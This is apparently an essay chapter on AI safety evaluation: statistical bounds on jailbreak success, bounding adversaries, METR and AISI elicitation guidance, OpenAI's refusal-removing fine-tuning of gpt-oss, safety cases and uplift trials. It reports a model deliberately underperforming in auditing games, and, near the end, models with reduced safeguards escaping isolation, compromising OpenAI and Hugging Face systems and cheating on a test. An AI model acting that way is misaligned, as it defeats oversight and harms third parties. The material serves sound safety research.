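Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they are eliciting a model's best performance, which implies that nobody knows s. Experiments on password-locked models give a rough estimate of s, but not for an ability that nobody has seen.

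### What repeated tries can show

Suppose the red team draws 300 prompts at random from a large collection, such as a log of users' requests, and none produces an exploit. If such prompts succeed at rate p, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, and smaller for any higher p. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%.

After n failed attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million failures. This assumes the attempts are independent. If a team sent ten prompts 30 times each, and the model always treats a given prompt the same way, the team has only ten independent observations and the bound is about 26%.

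The 300 failed attempts bound the average success rate at 1% only for prompts drawn in the same way. Random sampling gives no bound for inputs that an adversary chooses, however many failures the team collects. A model might refuse every prompt in the collection but comply whenever someone uses a particular strange phrase, and an attacker who knew the phrase would succeed on every try.

Even without an adversary, a released model may receive billions of requests, far more than any test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of failures by estimating how close each prompt came to working. A prompt that has produced only refusals may still have a small chance of producing something harmful. Let Q(n) be the value of p(x) that one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

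−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where they estimate C and k from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a chance of success above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a chance above 10⁻⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If that pattern holds, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 prompts and 1.8 at 100,000. The best of 100,000 prompts would then work about 1.7% of the time, even though sending each of the original 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have produced no successes.

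Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method is useful for planning a release, but it assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt. It extends the sampling bound to larger numbers of ordinary attempts but does not address deliberately chosen inputs.

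Under METR's rule, evaluators can say that a model scores below a danger threshold only if the 95% confidence interval lies wholly below it. If the interval includes the threshold, they should rerun all the tasks until it lies wholly below, or treat the model as above the threshold. They must also correct for checking the results several times, because each check is another chance to stop when the model happens to have failed unusually often.

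Sampling is much better suited to showing that a model is reliable. If a model answers all 300 randomly chosen tasks correctly, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such tasks is below about 1%. But someone has to check the answers, and nobody could check 300 claims that a program has no flaws left.

### A stand-in at least as dangerous

Nobody can try every input in F. The company can instead look for a tester who would search F at least as well as the people it fears.

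Redwood Research describes a four-step procedure for estimating risk. The developer first chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors a model plants per month. It then builds a proxy task, a safe exercise that resembles the dangerous activity or contains easier parts of it. Third, it draws out the best performance it can on the proxy, replacing the feared person or model with a test adversary (a "bounding adversary") that is at least as dangerous. Finally, it uses the result to estimate how much harm could occur in real use. If the test adversary really is that dangerous and fails, the feared person or model should fail too.

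When the potential attackers are human, the developer compares their labor and skill with those of its testers, as in the earlier example of 100 contractors and the lone-wolf terrorists. According to AISI, malicious users differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, whether they know enough about the subject to write good prompts and assess the answers, and how much computing power they can afford.

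Evaluators can make up for some disadvantages with privileged access, such as versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage lasts only while attackers lack the same access, so it mostly disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights. They also doubt that evaluators could match a hostile state, whose abilities are mostly secret and therefore hard to estimate. A state might spend heavily on a model that is better than its own staff, though it has little reason to do so for a worse one.

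The comparison also goes out of date as methods improve. A developer who repeats the test can react if the model turns out more dangerous than expected, but only if the weights are still secure on the developer's servers.

A company cannot compare labor and skill for a superhuman model acting on its own, because it cannot hire contractors who are better than the model at what the model does best. It can train a copy of the model to attack as effectively as possible, but the trainers can reward only attacks that they recognize as good. Barnett and Thiergart add that trainers have no examples of a kind of software flaw that people have never identified. The original model may therefore be more dangerous than the copy, so a failed attack by the copy proves little about the original's risk.

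Human misuse is easier to bound, even when the model is superhuman, because an ability that no human can draw out does not help a human attacker. The red team has to be better than the attackers at using the model, but not better than the model itself. This holds as long as the attackers cannot do something the testers overlooked.

### Testing for misuse

Jailbreak defense and capability elicitation largely overlap in tests of what people could do with a dangerous model. The evaluator plays the attacker, and experts can usually judge the result. If people with a helpful-only model and good tools still fail, that is much better evidence of safety than a refusal from the released version. This is because a jailbreaker also has to get past the refusals, and the jailbreak may make the model's answers worse (the "jailbreak tax").

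METR's guidelines deal with what to do when the model fails. They sort failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, or a bug that cuts off the instructions.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent may check its work so carefully that it runs out of budget, for example.

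METR's evaluators work on all three using a set of practice tasks. In the final test, they must correct every spurious failure or count the run as a success, while real failures that they tried to fix can count as failures. They may therefore record a refusal as a success for the model, although in a jailbreak test the same refusal is a success for the defense.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong. This checks s in the formula above. METR also suggests adding a safety margin for improvements that other people might make later. It based the categories on experience and calls its recommendations informed guesses, since it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

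AISI's protocol presents similar guidance as a checklist. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report both positive and negative results in a shared format. This makes a failed attempt easier to interpret, because colleagues can see what the researchers tried and add what they missed.

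The categories are harder to apply to superhuman work. METR expects that an attentive person without special expertise can spot spurious failures caused by a model's habits. A model that underperforms on purpose could produce mistakes that look like real failures, as Cedar did in the auditing games. An unintentional failure on a superhuman task may also look real only because nobody has thought of the fix.

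### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

In August 2025, OpenAI applied the idea of a test adversary before publishing the weights of its model gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a malicious party could modify the model once the weights were public, so testing only the original would miss part of the risk.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an adversary that has strong technical skills, can collect specialist data, and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a frontier model from scratch. They simulated this adversary with OpenAI's own best reinforcement learning methods, which few real attackers could match at the time.

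They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it for biology and hacking.

The biology training used a web browser and specialist data. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. A developer who tested only the released model would have missed this capability. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though Wallace and colleagues had created extra training data for that skill.

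Training the model on 264 hacking challenges made little difference, and its improvement on professional-level ones was within the margin of error. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access didn't help much either, because the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts. It solved none of the simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time or giving up too early.

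Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and several ways of choosing among repeated attempts, none of which added more than four percentage points. Simply allowing more attempts was more promising. They estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once if given 367 tries at each. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws at home could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not, so whether 367 tries belong in F depends on what the attacker is doing.

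Overall, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below its "High" threshold for both kinds of risk. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold even after this training, and the company released it.

This is much stronger evidence than a refusal test would have been. But it bounds the risk from only one kind of adversary using the methods of 2025, and it depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. An attacker can try to fix all three later, since OpenAI cannot recall published weights.

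Wallace and colleagues also asked how much gpt-oss added to the risk from existing open models, and found that it added little. If developers repeat this comparison for each release, every model may seem acceptable because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, even though a series of such releases can greatly advance the frontier of open models. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk too.

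### From test results to a safety case

Test results alone do not show that a model is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that it is safe to release. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) makes an inability argument about cyberattacks, which is that the system could not cause the harm even without safeguards. A jailbreak cannot undermine such an argument, because the argument does not rely on refusals.

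The template splits the claim that there is no unacceptable cyber risk into smaller claims that evidence can support. For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert using the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks and checks whether the model lets a non-expert perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level up. The developer starts with the easiest ways to cause harm, assuming that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

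Goemans and colleagues attach possible objections, called defeaters, to the claims. For instance, the proxy tasks may not resemble real attacks, or the evaluators may not have drawn out the model's full ability. The second objection is the whole problem of s again, shown as a single box in the diagram.

The template has no comparable test for new kinds of attack, because developers cannot list attacks that nobody has imagined. It relies instead on monitoring after release, a promise to revise the safety case, and a plan for responding. This is sensible for a hosted model but much less reassuring for one with public weights. The template also bounds only the abilities people already understand, and probably leaves the most worrying superhuman abilities to monitoring.

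In a follow-up, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) asked how confident a developer could be in such an argument. They examined a small part of the template that holds only if all seven of its components are true. If the components are independent and each has probability c of being true, the argument holds with probability c⁷, which is only about 70% when c is 95%. To reach 95% overall, each component needs a probability of about 99.3%.

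Where sampling applies, a developer can reach such confidence with fairly little extra testing, because raising confidence in a 1% bound from 95% to 99.3% takes about 500 failed attempts instead of 300. More failed attempts don't help show that a set of exercises represents real attacks, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could be 99.3% sure of such judgments. They add that the requirement may be less severe if several different arguments support the same claim.

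Developers have since begun to discuss safety cases for their own work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

### When the model can do it

An inability argument claims that a model is safe because it can't cause a particular harm, so one success that matters is enough to refute it. AISI built a simulated network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke into the network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

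The successes prove that the newer models have the ability, and their consistency suggests the models are reliable at that task. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence about its ability, for the same reasons as GPT-4 Turbo's 5%.

OpenAI had already stopped arguing that this model lacked dangerous cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, places GPT-6 Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach it. Once a model reaches that level, its developer has to argue that safeguards will stop people from using the ability, and that argument has to cover every input an attacker could feasibly find. Elicitation has shown that the model is dangerous, so the rest of the safety argument depends on jailbreak defense.

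Testing without safeguards has itself also become dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the models took information that helped them cheat on the test. A helpful-only model is a good stand-in for a malicious user's tool, but a developer can no longer assume it will stay in the test environment.

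### Measuring what people can do

All of these tests examine a model, although the harm depends on what a person can do with it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring this directly, by comparing people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. They define uplift as

U = (performance with the model) / (performance without it).

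If people succeed three times as often with the model as without it, U = 3. If nobody could do the task without the model and some can with it, U is infinite, which is itself treated as a warning. The model is also tested alone to find out whether the people contribute anything.

A trial that finds no significant difference is another kind of failed attempt. CSIS describes two biology studies with apparently conflicting results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing the multistep work itself. Writing a plan and carrying it out are different tasks, so both results may well be right.

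The laboratory result still does not show that the effect is zero. Suppose 5% of people could finish the work without help and the model doubled that to 10%. A trial with 75 people in each group would usually miss the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, recruit enough people to detect it, and claim safety only if the data rule out an effect of that size. Most behavioral researchers try mainly to avoid false alarms, but here missing a real effect would be worse.

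### Why one model's refusals do not bound the risk

An attacker can also use more than one model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model only on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

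Such an attack involves no jailbreak. The safeguarded model refuses everything it should, so its attack success rate could be exactly zero. The harmful output comes from the other model, whose refusals the attacker has already removed. Kaunismaa and colleagues still see some value in the safeguards, because training the other model on openly harmful answers worked better than training it on answers the safeguards allow. But if a developer shows that no feasible prompt gets a forbidden answer from its model, that result covers only what the model itself will say.

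To bound the risk, the set F has to contain everything the attacker can combine, including open models, search engines and whatever the safeguarded model will explain without a jailbreak. Evaluators would need to give their test adversary all of these and measure what it can accomplish.

The browser's maker is exposed to this too. Even if its red team is right that the hosted model will never write an exploit, a criminal may still use one that an open model wrote.
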